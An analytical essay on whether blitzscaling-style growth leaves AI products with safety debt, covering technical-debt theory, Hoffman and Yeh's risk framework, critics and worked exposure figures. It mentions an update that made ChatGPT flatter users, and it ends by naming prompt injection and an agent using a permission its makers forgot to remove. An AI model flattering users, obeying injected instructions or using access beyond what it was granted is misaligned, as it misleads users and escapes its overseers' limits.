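# Growth-First Startup Doctrine and Safety Debt in AI Products

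## The question, and what technical debt means

A company that ships an AI product with a known defect to win a market may be taking on a debt that its engineers could identify and quantify, or it may only be running a risk that sometimes turns out badly. The difference shows in a year when nothing goes wrong. If the company was only running a risk, it keeps that year's gains and owes nothing, but if it took on a debt, it still has to make the repair, which may have become more expensive.

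Growth-first doctrine is the advice to put speed and market share ahead of fixing known defects. Its best-known version is blitzscaling, Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh's term for putting speed before efficiency while the outcome is still uncertain. A company that follows this advice might build up safety debt, which is the work needed to close the gap between the safety measures a product has and those it needs. The term is adapted from technical debt, which programmers have used since the 1990s to mean the future work created by a shortcut that lets them ship software sooner.

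### Cunningham's metaphor

The comparison with borrowing comes from Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a conference report on WyCash+, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. A small team grew the product step by step from a working prototype and rewrote its mature sections many times as the programmers came to understand the problem better. Cunningham wrote that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite, and every minute that programmers later spend on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. Cunningham warned that enough unpaid debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. In the same analogy, the older practice of working out a program in detail before writing any of it meant paying in full up front.

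Cunningham also said that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely. In the original metaphor, then, the programmers who take on the debt repay it themselves, or their colleagues in the same firm do. At most, the customer notices that new features arrive more slowly.

The metaphor spread, and many bloggers took it to mean that a team could write bad code now and do a good job later. Cunningham corrected them in a 2009 video, which Kim and Wang transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*. "I'm never in favor of writing code poorly", he said. He did favour rushing software out to get experience with it, even when the team only partly understood the problem, but the code had to express that understanding as well as the team could at the time. The team then had to repay the debt by reworking the program to reflect what it had learned, until it looked as if the programmers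 had known what they were doing all along. This worked only if the code was clean enough to rework. Teams that never reworked their programs were like people who run up a credit card until all their income goes on interest.

### Four kinds of debt

Cunningham's correction left open what to call careless work. The programmer Robert Martin argued that a mess is not a debt, and that the word should apply only when a team makes a considered decision to trade long-term soundness for a short-term gain. Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, thought in *Technical Debt Quadrant* (2009) that a metaphor should be judged by whether it is useful, and that this was therefore the wrong dispute to have. He proposed sorting debts by two separate tests: whether the team knows it is borrowing, and whether the borrowing is sensible.

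Debt is deliberate and prudent when a team takes it on after asking whether an earlier release is worth more than the work of fixing the code later. It is deliberate and reckless when a team knows good practice but goes "quick and dirty" anyway because it thinks it doesn't have time to do otherwise. Inadvertent and reckless debt comes from programmers who don't know good practice and so don't realize how much debt they are taking on. Fowler considered inadvertent and prudent debt inevitable even for excellent teams, since it can take a year of work on a program to discover what its design should have been. This is the kind Cunningham described in the video.

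Growth-first doctrine concerns defects that the company knows about, so any debt it produces is deliberate. Whether that debt is prudent remains in dispute, and the test for prudence is less firm than it looks. Fowler judges prudence by how carefully the team thought. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026), a paper on early-stage software, moves the test "from the decision-maker's mind to the instrument's payoff", so a team can deliberate carefully and still hold a bad debt. The paper also notes that research on technical debt uses financial terms as descriptive metaphors and seldom as a model for calculation.

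### What the strict definition leaves out

Specialists now define technical debt more narrowly than most people who use the phrase. *Examples of Technical Debt's Cybersecurity Impact* (Nord, Ozkaya and Woody, 2021), a guide from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes it from defects and vulnerabilities. A defect is an error that makes a program malfunction. A vulnerability is a weakness that a capable attacker can exploit. Technical debt consists of design choices that are expedient in the short term but make later changes more costly or impossible. On these definitions, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has a defect, but it has technical debt only if the way the company built it makes that defect harder to repair.

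One of their examples shows how the categories are connected. An automated scan of a program found dead code, 120 circular dependencies between modules, and 37 cases of excessively deep inheritance, in which parts of a program derive from other parts through too many layers. None of these problems was itself a security hole, but the team had already received two reports of vulnerabilities in the dead code, and the circular dependencies and deep inheritance made other vulnerabilities slower to find and fix. Programmers could delete the dead code during ordinary work, but the circular dependencies needed a redesign.

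The stricter usage also excludes harm to users. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) confines the impact of technical debt to "internal system qualities", mainly how easily engineers can maintain a system and develop it further. Applying the term to a product's safety therefore stretches it, because some of the harm falls on users and bystanders who didn't take on the debt.

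### Principal and interest

The financial terms "principal" and "interest" apply fairly precisely to technical debt. The principal is the work it would have taken to close a gap when the gap was created, and the interest is the work added while the gap stays open. If a fix would take 2 engineer-months at launch and the work grows by 10% a month, the fix takes 2 × 1.1^*t* engineer-months after *t* months. That is about 3.5 engineer-months after half a year and about 6.3 after a year, of which 2 are principal and 4.3 are interest.

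This result depends on the rate, and the 10% is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic. At 1% a month, the same fix takes about 2.25 engineer-months after a year, a difference a fast-growing company would hardly notice. At zero, postponing the fix adds no engineering work. If better tools make the repair easier over time, the rate is negative and waiting saves money.

Fowler (2019) counts interest differently, as extra effort on other work. In an example from *Technical Debt*, a new feature takes six days in a confusing program but would take four in a well-organised one. The two extra days are interest, and the principal is the five days it would take to tidy the program. Tidying first isn't worthwhile for a single feature, because the work would take nine days instead of six. For three similar features, it would save a day, taking 17 days instead of 18. Fowler adds that no one can measure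 any of this effort objectively and that estimates of it are poor.

In Fowler's account, interest on technical debt comes due only when somebody has to change the code, so a team can safely leave an ugly but stable part of the program alone. This reasoning does not apply to safety, because a missing safeguard in a chatbot exposes people to risk every time they use the product, even if no engineer ever opens that part of the code again.

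Two papers suggest why the cost of a repair might grow. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026), a framework for AI agents, estimates principal from the cost of repairing each faulty component, a premium for each pair of faulty components that depend on one another, and the cost of retesting afterwards. The premium can rise quickly, since three components that all depend on one another make 3 pairs and six make 15. A company that keeps building on a weak part adds pairs. *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt* (Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi, 2026) gives a similar reason why debt in a system's core structure is often more expensive to repair than debt in one stretch of code: it spreads through whatever depends on it. Both accounts make growth plausible for some defects, but neither gives a monthly rate for AI products.

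### What machine learning added

About a decade ago, the idea reached machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to data instead of writing out its rules. Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus others of their own. The paper dealt with systems that filtered spam or chose which advertisements to show, and it predates chatbots built on large language models by years. But three of the mechanisms it describes still matter, because each explains how a repair can become difficult without anyone noticing.

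The paper first discusses entanglement. A model mixes its inputs together, so changing one can alter the weight it gives to all the others. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and it means that engineers cannot improve one part in isolation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case that fits closely, in which an update made the model behind ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, and its early assessment was that together they may have led to the flattery.

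Feedback loops arise when a system affects the data it later learns from. Hidden feedback loops run through the outside world and link systems that have no connection in code. If one model picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving the first changes what visitors click on, which changes how the second behaves. Two investment firms' trading models can influence each other in the same way, so a bug in one may change the other's bids.

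The paper calls the third mechanism undeclared consumers. One team publishes its model's predictions or writes them to a log, and another team, often under deadline pressure, starts feeding them into its own system without telling the first. After that, any change to the model, even a correction, may break a system that the model's makers do not know exists.

Sculley and colleagues offered no strict measure of technical debt and said that none was available. They warned that a team's ability to keep moving quickly is not evidence of low debt, because the full consequences appear only with time. This warning applies directly to growth-first companies, since speed is the first evidence they can offer. However, the paper is based on professional experience and contains no count of how often any of these problems occurred.

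*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies, identifies 31 types of technical debt in AI systems and links them to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. The links are drawn from what the literature reports and do not show how often debt led to accidents. For software built on language models, *PromptDebt* (2025) examines debts that developers admit to in their own projects and finds that the most common kind specific to such models concerns prompts, the written instructions that steer them. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) lists typical symptoms, such as prompts without owners or tests and phrases whose purpose no one remembers. It argues that most of this debt never appears in such surveys, because developers cannot admit to a failure that no test would reveal.

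### Where a defect can sit

How much a repair costs depends heavily on where the defect is, and an AI product includes more than its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards at several stages, from the choice of training data to content filters and human oversight in use, but says they do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in every context. A defect can occur in any of roughly five parts of a chatbot or an AI agent.

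| Part | Example of a defect | What engineers can change in hours | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A learned habit of flattering users | Which version is in service, if an earlier one is sound | A corrected model, which needs further training and fresh tests |
| Instructions (the standing text that the model receives with each conversation) | A line that makes answers too short to be useful | The wording | Testing the new wording with every model that uses it |
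| Filters | A harmful request gets through | A blocked term or a threshold | Retraining, where the filter is itself a trained model |
| Connected tools | An agent can delete files without asking | The agent's access, by withdrawing it | A redesign of permissions |
| Monitoring | No alert for a certain kind of harm | A simple alert | A reliable way to detect the harm; no one can recover records that the company never kept |

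OpenAI's flattering update shows both the fast and slow routes. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Staff rewrote the model's instructions late that night, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version helps only when that version lacks the defect. Otherwise the company has to train the model further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training pushes it towards those that score well. OpenAI had made five major updates of this sort in roughly a year, which gives an idea of the usual pace, though an urgent correction might go faster.

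A part that engineers can change in hours may still stay broken for weeks, because someone has to find the fault first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes, all outside the model. The changes affected the quality of the assistant's work, not safety, and each was simple to undo once staff had identified it. Anthropic lowered a default setting on March 4 and restored it on April 7. A bug that made the assistant lose track of its earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests, went out on March 26, and lasted until April 10. A new instruction meant to keep answers short stayed in place from April 16 to April 20.

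Quick repairs can also create debt. Nord and colleagues describe developers who rush out a patch for a security problem without looking for its cause, so the vulnerability returns and the patch makes the program harder to understand. An instruction that restrains a badly trained model is a similar patch. It is worth writing because it may protect users the same evening, but the underlying behavior remains in the model, and the instruction may stop working when the company moves to the next model.

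## The case for growing first

Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh, the best-known advocates of growing first, accept that neglected problems can become more expensive to fix. Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and invests in start-ups at the venture capital firm Greylock, and Yeh is an entrepreneur and writer. In *Responsible Blitzscaling*, a chapter of their 2018 book *Blitzscaling*, they warn large companies to deal with the problems they ignored while growing before someone forces them to. Doing so under pressure, they write, "will almost certainly be more costly and more painful". They still defend the neglect, because a company that stops to fix its problems while competing for a new market may lose that market.

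### From a motto to a strategy

Earlier versions of the idea were milder. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur, popularised the minimum viable product in *The Lean Startup* (2011). It is a first version with just enough features for a company to learn whether customers want it, and most of what it leaves out is extra features. In *The LinkedIn co-founder on "Blitzscaling" a company while mitigating risk* (Brancaccio and Mehta, 2018), Hoffman says LinkedIn launched with only profiles, invitations and limited messaging. He advises founders to launch early enough to be embarrassed by the product, since the company that learns first from its customers is often the first to grow large.

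Facebook's version went further. In *Facebook IPO*, the letter to investors that accompanied the company's filing to go public, Zuckerberg (2012) complained that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear making mistakes more than missing opportunities. Facebook's staff had a saying to counter this, "Move fast and break things", and Zuckerberg explained that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". VentureBeat noted the similarity to Ries's book at the time and thought it remarkable to find such a creed in a document for investors.

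Zuckerberg dropped the motto two years later because it had stopped making the company fast. At a developer conference in April 2014, he replaced it with "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). Fixing bugs "was slowing us down", he said, according to AP. In Cunningham's terms, the interest had used up the time saved by tolerating bugs. Zuckerberg also promised to fix major bugs within 48 hours and keep core interfaces for outside programmers stable for two years (The Next Web, 2014). But Facebook already connected more than 800 million people in 2012, so the change doesn't show that it should have been careful from the start.

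Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, thought people often misunderstood the company's slogan. In *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, he compares the company to a hiker on a hilltop who sees higher mountains and must go down into a valley to reach them. Facebook did this when it opened its college network to everyone and risked losing the students. On this reading, the slogan is about a company risking its own success, which outsiders have little reason to object to. Tolerating bugs is harder to defend, because the people who run into them didn't choose to take the risk.

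The attitude lasted longer than the wording, and by February 2023 *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things* (Meyer, 2023) was describing the attitude's return at the largest technology companies.

### Why delay looks like the largest risk

Hoffman and Yeh (2019) try to specify when speed deserves priority. In *The Blitzscaling Basics*, an article adapted from their book, they sort growth by whether a company puts speed or efficiency first and whether it can be confident that its spending will pay off.

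| | The company is uncertain of the result | The company is fairly certain of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency first | Classic start-up growth | Classic scale-up growth |
| Speed first | Blitzscaling | Fastscaling |

A company that fastscales wastes money at a predictable rate, so investors can estimate the likely return, whereas one that blitzscales wastes money without knowing whether it will get any back. In the usual sequence, a start-up grows efficiently until it reaches product–market fit, meaning its product meets strong demand. It then blitzscales until it dominates its market, and slows down through the two more certain kinds of growth. Their example of blitzscaling's pace is Amazon, which grew from 151 employees and $5.1 million in revenue in 1996 to 7,600 employees and $1.64 billion in revenue in 1999.

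The argument for growing so fast begins with network effects, the tendency of some products to become more useful as more people use them. A professional network with ten members is of little use to any of them, and Airbnb needs hosts to attract guests and guests to attract hosts. Customers in these markets go where other customers already are, so the first company to become large tends to stay large. Hoffman and Yeh call this first-scaler advantage, and a company can gain it without launching first. The Computer History Museum's *Blitzscaling*, an account of a 2018 talk, reports Hoffman's view that growing fast matters more than being first.

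Size then attracts the people and money needed for further growth. Talented people prefer to work for the market leader, where they can have more influence and their shares are more likely to become valuable. Investors prefer to back it because its size makes their forecasts less uncertain. Better staff build better products and new capital pays for expansion, so the lead widens. Hoffman and Yeh compare Twitter with Tumblr, two social media companies that grew very fast. Twitter hired an executive who had helped Google grow, and its market value peaked at nearly $37 billion. Tumblr was in New York, where such people were harder to find, and sold itself to Yahoo for about $1 billion. Hoffman and Yeh admit that luck may have played a part.

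If each of these steps holds, a month's delay risks losing the whole market. "If you lose, efficiency is completely irrelevant", they write. Bill Gates likewise writes in the book's foreword (available as a sample on Litres) that a few months' hesitation can decide who leads and who has to catch up.

The reasoning is strong when its premises are true, as some invented figures show. Suppose that winning a market is worth $10 billion, and that delaying growth by three months to repair a defect lowers a company's chance of winning from 30% to 25%. The delay costs the company $500 million in expected value. If the repair costs $2 million now and $20 million in a year, postponing it is an easy choice. This result depends on the five-point drop, which occurs only if the market rewards whoever grows fastest. The calculation also leaves out any harm the defect does to users during the year, unless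 the company expects to pay for it.

Hoffman and Yeh don't mention a limit to the claim about talent. Research by Bort, Wiklund and Yu, summarised in *The Hidden Cost of Startup Growth* (2025) from Syracuse University's Whitman School, found that employee satisfaction peaked when a company's workforce was growing by about 138% a year. Faster growth can erode trust and intensify office politics. The finding is still favourable to fast-growing companies, since that rate more than doubles a company's staff each year. But Amazon's workforce grew by an average of about 270% a year over the three years that Hoffman and Yeh admire.

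*Blitzscaling* also has critics who agree that speed wins. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) accepts that technology markets are winner-takes-all, but argues that rushing an ordinary project is a poor way to gain speed because it raises the risk of failure. It argues that companies can move fast more safely by building from repeatable modules. If that is right, whether a company has to choose between speed and soundness depends partly on how it has organised its work.

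### Which problems to leave alone

Hoffman calls the daily practice letting fires burn. In *Why the best entrepreneurs let fires burn*, he writes that a growing start-up has more problems than it can solve, so its founders must decide which ones they absolutely have to fight. His examples are serious. When Selina Tobaccowala joined the survey company SurveyMonkey, she discovered that it had no backups of its customers' data. LinkedIn ran for six years without a failover database, a standby that takes over when the main one breaks. Hoffman writes that a company that studies such a problem for six months to get it right is six months behind, but he adds that a fire left too long will burn the company.

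Customer complaints are among the problems a fast-growing company may neglect. At PayPal, the online payments company where Reid Hoffman was an early executive, emailed complaints were growing exponentially. Hoffman told Marinova (2018), in *Hey Reid Hoffman, What Is Blitzscaling?*, that the company could survive low ratings for a while because people needed the service. The reasoning is that a company should build for its future customers because they will vastly outnumber its present ones. But he also warned that "ignoring your customers forever is a recipe for death," so the neglect has to be temporary and partial.

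Hoffman and Yeh also say when not to blitzscale. A company with no competitors and no need for a critical mass of users should generally choose something closer to fastscaling and watch what each customer costs. They also say nobody should blitzscale an idea that will never work as a business. Hoffman told GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, that blitzscaling is a response to competition or to the needs of a particular product, not the goal. *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy*, a 2019 essay by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, criticizes blitzscaling but treats the conditions for it as sensible. It lists them as a very large market, a lasting advantage from growing faster than rivals, a cheap way to reach customers, and high profit margins on each sale.

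The exception that matters most for safety came up in the interview with Brancaccio and Mehta. Hoffman said that the advice to launch an embarrassing product applied mostly to the consumer internet. Brancaccio then suggested that the maker of a new medical device should not release something imperfect. "One hundred percent", Hoffman replied, and mentioned an essay he and Yeh had written on the failure of the blood-testing company Theranos.

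### Responsible blitzscaling

For products between a networking site and a medical device, Hoffman and Yeh sort risks by whether they are known or unknown, and whether they are systemic or non-systemic. A non-systemic risk affects at most a part of the system. A systemic risk can damage or destroy the whole system, directly or through a chain of further failures.

Hoffman and Yeh then describe four responses to risk. A company may act decisively at once, as Airbnb did in 2011 when it guaranteed hosts up to $50,000 for property damage after a guest wrecked a host's home. It may apply a temporary patch and delay the permanent fix, as PayPal did by covering users' losses from credit card fraud while it improved its fraud detection. It may note a problem and commit to dealing with it later, as PayPal did with illegal transactions while its volume was low and it judged them very unlikely. Finally,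 it may do nothing about the problem, which Hoffman and Yeh recommend for risks that are both unknown and non-systemic. In course material titled *Thinking about risk*, they say that a localised failure with minimal impact is acceptable because each problem a company stops to solve slows it down.

"The system" means different things in these examples. It means society in the examples of nuclear war and an engineered pandemic, but with Airbnb and PayPal it mainly means the company, which would have failed if hosts or users had stopped trusting it. A danger to the public is also a danger to the company when it would ruin the business, but a product can also harm people the company could survive without.

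Hoffman closed part of that gap in 2019. At a Stanford conference on AI ethics that VentureBeat covered, he named three kinds of risk that a fast-growing company should deal with beforehand: catastrophic risk to individuals, systemic risk to the company's own systems, and risk to many users. He advised founders to think early about what could go wrong, and later to hire people whose whole job is to find such risks. The first kind is the important addition because it covers a disaster that harms one person but not the company.

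### A chatbot with a rare but grave failure

Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, instead of directing them to help, in one conversation in ten million. At 100,000 conversations a day, this happens about once every 100 days. At 100 million a day, the same defect at the same rate causes it about ten times a day.

Under the 2018 chapter, a small company could call this risk local and commit to dealing with it later, as PayPal did with illegal transactions. Under the 2019 rule, it would have to act before release, even if few people use the product, because the harm to an individual is catastrophic. The later rule fits the case better. PayPal could postpone its work on fraud without harming users because it could refund their money, but no company can reverse a death. The nearest equivalent to PayPal's patch would be an instruction for the chatbot to refer anyone who mentions suicide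 to a helpline.

Even with the stricter rule, the company may not know that it has the problem. If the true rate is one in ten million, there is about a 37% chance that ten million test conversations will contain no failure. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the company would need about 30 million conversations without a failure, which is 300 days of use at its early volume. Testers are more likely to find the failure if they write conversations to provoke it, but they then learn only whether it can happen, not how often it will. Until somebody finds it, the risk is unknown and appears to be local, and Hoffman and Yeh would put off dealing with a risk of that kind.

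Growth then changes the category. They acknowledge this, calling the distinction dynamic and observing that deceptive content on Facebook would have mattered much less if the site had stayed a network for students at elite colleges. For the middle stage of growth they propose a test, asking what will be "functionally impossible to fix at scale" if the company doesn't fix it now. They stress "impossible" rather than "difficult" because a pause at this stage might hand the market to a competitor. But few faults in a chatbot are impossible to correct later. A company could apply the test honestly, postpone the repair, and go from one grave failure every 100 days to ten a day before it checked again.

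People also disagree about what kind of product a chatbot is. It reaches the public the way any consumer website does, and the advice to launch a product while it is still embarrassing suits consumer websites. But some people ask a chatbot about drug doses or tell it that they want to die, and then it does part of the work of a doctor or a crisis line. Hoffman's exception for medical devices would seem to cover those conversations, although the company can't release the chatbot without some users having them.

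Hoffman would resist a demand that the failure never happen. At Stanford he said that people who insist on "a zero percent chance of a bad outcome" end up doing almost nothing, and that patients will die of cancers that AI could have helped to treat. This is a reasonable point about a technology that saves lives, but Hoffman gave no number for an acceptable rate of grave failure. The company that has to choose that number gains users by releasing sooner, and much of the harm from a bad choice falls on other people.

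### Does growing first win markets?

This weighing assumes that haste wins markets, which O'Reilly doubted. He called blitzscaling "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy" because people study the few companies that grew recklessly and won, and overlook the hundreds or thousands that did the same and disappeared. Studying only the winners cannot show whether the strategy improved their chances.

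O'Reilly also disputed the claim that fast growth made Google, Amazon and Facebook successful. In his view, they grew fast because they had better products and business models. Google raised only $36 million before it went public, about as much as the ride-hailing company Sidecar raised before it went out of business. Amazon raised $108 million in venture capital. Facebook raised $2.3 billion, but insiders told him that it ran close to breaking even from fairly early on.

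O'Reilly's own career provides evidence for both sides. His company launched GNN, an early web portal, in 1993, and he sold it to AOL two years later because keeping up would have required huge amounts of outside capital. Yahoo took venture capital, grew faster and beat AOL, as Hoffman and Yeh would predict, but Google then displaced Yahoo. Similarly, Netscape raised tens of millions of dollars from investors and overtook O'Reilly's web server software, but Microsoft then beat Netscape. In both markets, the company that grew faster won at first but did not keep its lead for long. Waymo is another reason to doubt that the first company to grow large must win, because it moved more slowly than some rivals in self-driving cars and still came to lead that market.

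By 2015, the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft had raised $7.3 billion and $2 billion, while Sidecar, whose founder had thought of the service first, had raised $35.5 million. O'Reilly accepts that Uber won by moving faster and breaking more rules, but adds that its price war with Lyft then cost it most in the cities where its market share was largest. He thinks blitzscaling is a good strategy for a company like Airbnb, with strong network effects and a clear way to make a profit, but that the book oversells it to everyone else.

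His objection is mainly about money, which limits what it shows about defects. A company can be frugal and still release products it knows are faulty. Facebook, for example, was close to profitable during the years when its engineers were breaking things.

Hoffman and Yeh replied in March 2019 with *The pioneers of Silicon Valley's fast culture on how to grow quickly*, whose title continues "not recklessly". They read O'Reilly as accusing them of encouraging irresponsible or even dangerous behaviour, and of preferring "runaway growth" to the virtues of going slowly. Their book gives some support to the distinction between quick and reckless growth, since it tells founders to sort risks and mitigate the systemic ones. The distinction answers the charge of irresponsibility better than the charge of survivorship bias, which can't be answered without counting failures as well as successes.

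*When do startups scale?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) examines whether start-ups that scale early are more likely to fail. Companies don't announce when they begin to scale, so Lee and Kim dated it from a start-up's first job posting for a manager or a salesperson. Their data covered 6.3 million postings from more than 38,000 American start-ups founded after 2010, and recorded which start-ups closed, were acquired or went public. Those that began to scale within 6 to 12 months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scalers made up for this by being acquired or going public more often.

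The pattern was especially strong among platform companies, which connect different groups of users. The standard argument for blitzscaling is based on these companies. Early scalers were also less likely to run A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions of a product. Lee and Kim suggest that scaling early commits a company to an idea before it knows whether the idea works. Lee had followed investors' advice to move fast and break things at his own start-up, which failed.

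These results weaken the general advice more than they weaken Hoffman and Yeh's version of it. In their article, a company usually blitzscales after finding product–market fit, and many firms that hire salespeople in their first year have surely not found it, though Hoffman told Marinova that companies are still working out their business plan when they start blitzscaling. The study also counts an exit of any size as a success, while venture capitalists depend on a few enormous wins. A strategy could make failure more common and still produce more companies like Facebook.

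Lee and Kim report an association, but other differences between the two groups may partly explain it. For example, firms entering established markets tend to scale earlier than firms in new ones, according to the Strategic Management Society's summary. Those firms may also face stronger competitors from the start. Lee allows an exception for companies that can gain an advantage only by monopolising their market, though he doubts there are many.

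### Whether AI companies fit the argument

Hoffman and Yeh expected their strategy to spread to AI, and Hoffman later co-founded a chatbot company, Inflection AI. At Fortune's AI conference in December 2023, he granted that people should pay attention to the risks, but said "the real important thing is to not fumble the future" (Fortune, 2023). He compared language models to cars, arguing that a society that had considered only crashes and injuries, and not the benefits, would have no cars today and would be worse off.

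The comparison supports having the technology. It gives a company less reason to release a product before repairing it, because the public loses little if the company waits and a rival releases a similar chatbot three months earlier. The company loses its competitive position, which matters a great deal to its investors. Blitzscaling is advice on avoiding that loss, but the benefits of cars or cancer treatment don't show that the loss deserves as much weight as harm to users. Hoffman has since made a separate argument for early release, that public use helps developers make AI safer.

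It is also unclear how far first-scaler advantage applies to AI products. Unlike a professional network, a chatbot is useful even if it has only one user, so the first step of the argument is weaker here. A company can still create network effects by getting other businesses to build on its model, or gain from size in other ways, such as learning from more conversations. Capital matters more than it did for the early web companies because training large models is expensive. This strengthens the later steps, since a company that looks like the leader can raise money that others can't, even if its customers have no reason to stay.

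O'Reilly (2024), in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, warns that when a few investors put billions of dollars into a few AI companies, they choose the winners before customers have had time to, and then need enormous returns. He accepts that some new technologies need a great deal of money, and gives Tesla and SpaceX as examples of companies that spent it properly, on research and factories. He wrote that the race among AI companies had already led to bad behaviour, citing reports that OpenAI had trained its models on copyrighted material from pirate sites. He also expected the race to shorten the period in which many small companies try different products and business models. His example of misconduct concerns copyright, not safety, but a team that wanted three more months to fix a known defect would face the same pressure, because the company's next round of funding may depend on staying ahead.

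## The case that fast-growing AI products build up safety debt

When a team postpones fixing a known defect because its company needs to stay ahead of competitors, software engineers call that a prioritisation decision. An early definition of safety debt is based on such decisions, although it came from a university project that was not competing for a market.

### From drones to frontier AI

In *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018) describe how their team at the University of Notre Dame built Dronology, a system for flying several small drones at once in emergencies such as river rescues. The system was meant to control up to 50 drones and keep them at least three metres apart. The team worked in short rounds called sprints. Early sprints delivered simultaneous flights, but reliable collision avoidance was harder and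 took several rounds of prototypes and redesign. The team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes so that field tests could continue.

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser called the outstanding work safety debt, which they defined as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that get a working release out quickly without meeting its safety requirements. The team tracked these obligations from sprint to sprint. One member, the safety master, had the final say on whether each release was safe, so that the team would not neglect safety to meet delivery deadlines. The debt was mild because the temporary rule kept the drones apart while the team worked on the real solution. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser do not claim that their process would suit other projects.

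Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, apply the term to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. They define safety debt as "the cost of closing the accumulated gaps" between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. The definition covers a gap whether a company left it open to beat a rival, overlooked it, or inherited it with a model bought from someone else. This breadth is useful to whoever manages the product, because users face the same danger in each case. It is less useful for judging growth-first doctrine, which can be blamed only for the gaps that haste leaves open.

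Wallich and Douglas argue that this debt is growing quickly. They write that developers racing for new capabilities often adopt safety measures that do not scale to more advanced and less transparent models. Suppose a company's staff check a chatbot by reading a sample of its answers. If the company turns the chatbot into an agent that takes 300 steps to finish a task, this check is no longer adequate, even though nobody has removed it, because the same staff now have 300 steps to check per task, and many of them make sense only in light of earlier ones.

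An internal Microsoft email about generative AI is some evidence of the attitude that would lead companies to postpone such work. An executive wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The New York Times reported the email, and Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, quotes it in the World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* The email shows how one executive thought about the race in general, but it does not identify a defect that Microsoft left in a product. Showing that safety debt accumulates rapidly would require more evidence, ideally counts of open gaps at several companies over several years.

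### Exposure

Principal and interest measure only the company's cost of fixing a safety gap. To account for the risk to people until the gap is fixed, we also need to measure exposure, which is the probability of harm during that time multiplied by the size of the harm.

Suppose a gap has a 2% chance each month of causing a single loss of $500,000. The exposure for one month is $10,000. Over a year, the chance of the loss is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%, and the exposure is about $108,000.

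Exposure and interest can change independently. Removing an agent's access to customers' files might take an engineer an hour at launch and the same hour a year later, so the interest is zero. But if ten times as many customers use the agent by then, the expected harm is roughly ten times as large. Conversely, tangled code behind a rarely used feature may take longer to repair every month while putting almost no one at risk. A company that counted only engineers' time would worry more about the tangled code than about the agent's access.

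Multiplying probability by loss also hides how large the loss could be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million and a 2% chance of losing $500,000 both give an exposure of $10,000, though a company might survive the smaller loss and not the larger. When the harm is a death, a money figure is even less informative, and it makes more sense to record the probability and the kind of harm separately.

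### Why it is harder to manage than technical debt

Wallich and Douglas name four properties that set safety debt apart. One is that capabilities and contexts shift unpredictably, so a product can fall short of the safety it needs even though nobody has made it worse. In the drone project, for example, the drones were able to return on command to their takeoff coordinates, which was a sensible safeguard on land. Then the rescue services asked for a new feature that would let them launch the drones from a boat. The boat would probably have moved by the time a drone came back, so the drone would land in the river. Even if the boat had stayed still, small errors in satellite positioning could have brought the drone down on someone aboard. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser's team caught this problem because they looked for new hazards at the start of every sprint.

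Closing a safety gap may also require solving an open scientific problem. With ordinary technical debt, someone usually knows how to fix the problem, even if no one has time to do it. The safeguards described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are not reliable in every context, so some gaps have no available fix. The company then can't estimate the principal, meaning the work needed to close the gap, let alone compare it with the consequences of waiting.

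The harm also falls largely on third parties. In Cunningham's original metaphor, the programmers repaid what they had borrowed. With safety debt, the company pays the principal and interest, but users and bystanders bear most of the exposure, which distorts the company's decision about whether to make repairs. Suppose the gap with a yearly exposure of $108,000 would cost $40,000 to repair. The repair is clearly worth it for everyone taken together. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, its share is $10,800 a year, and it saves money by waiting. That share depends on liability law and insurance.

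Finally, adversaries and AI systems may exploit a gap. A fault that shows up once in a million ordinary conversations looks negligible until someone finds the wording that triggers it and posts it online. Estimates of probability based on ordinary use are therefore too low once anyone has a reason to look for the fault. With agents, an attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Even without an attacker, an agent that has learned to finish tasks might use a permission that its makers forgot to remove, because that is the shortest route.

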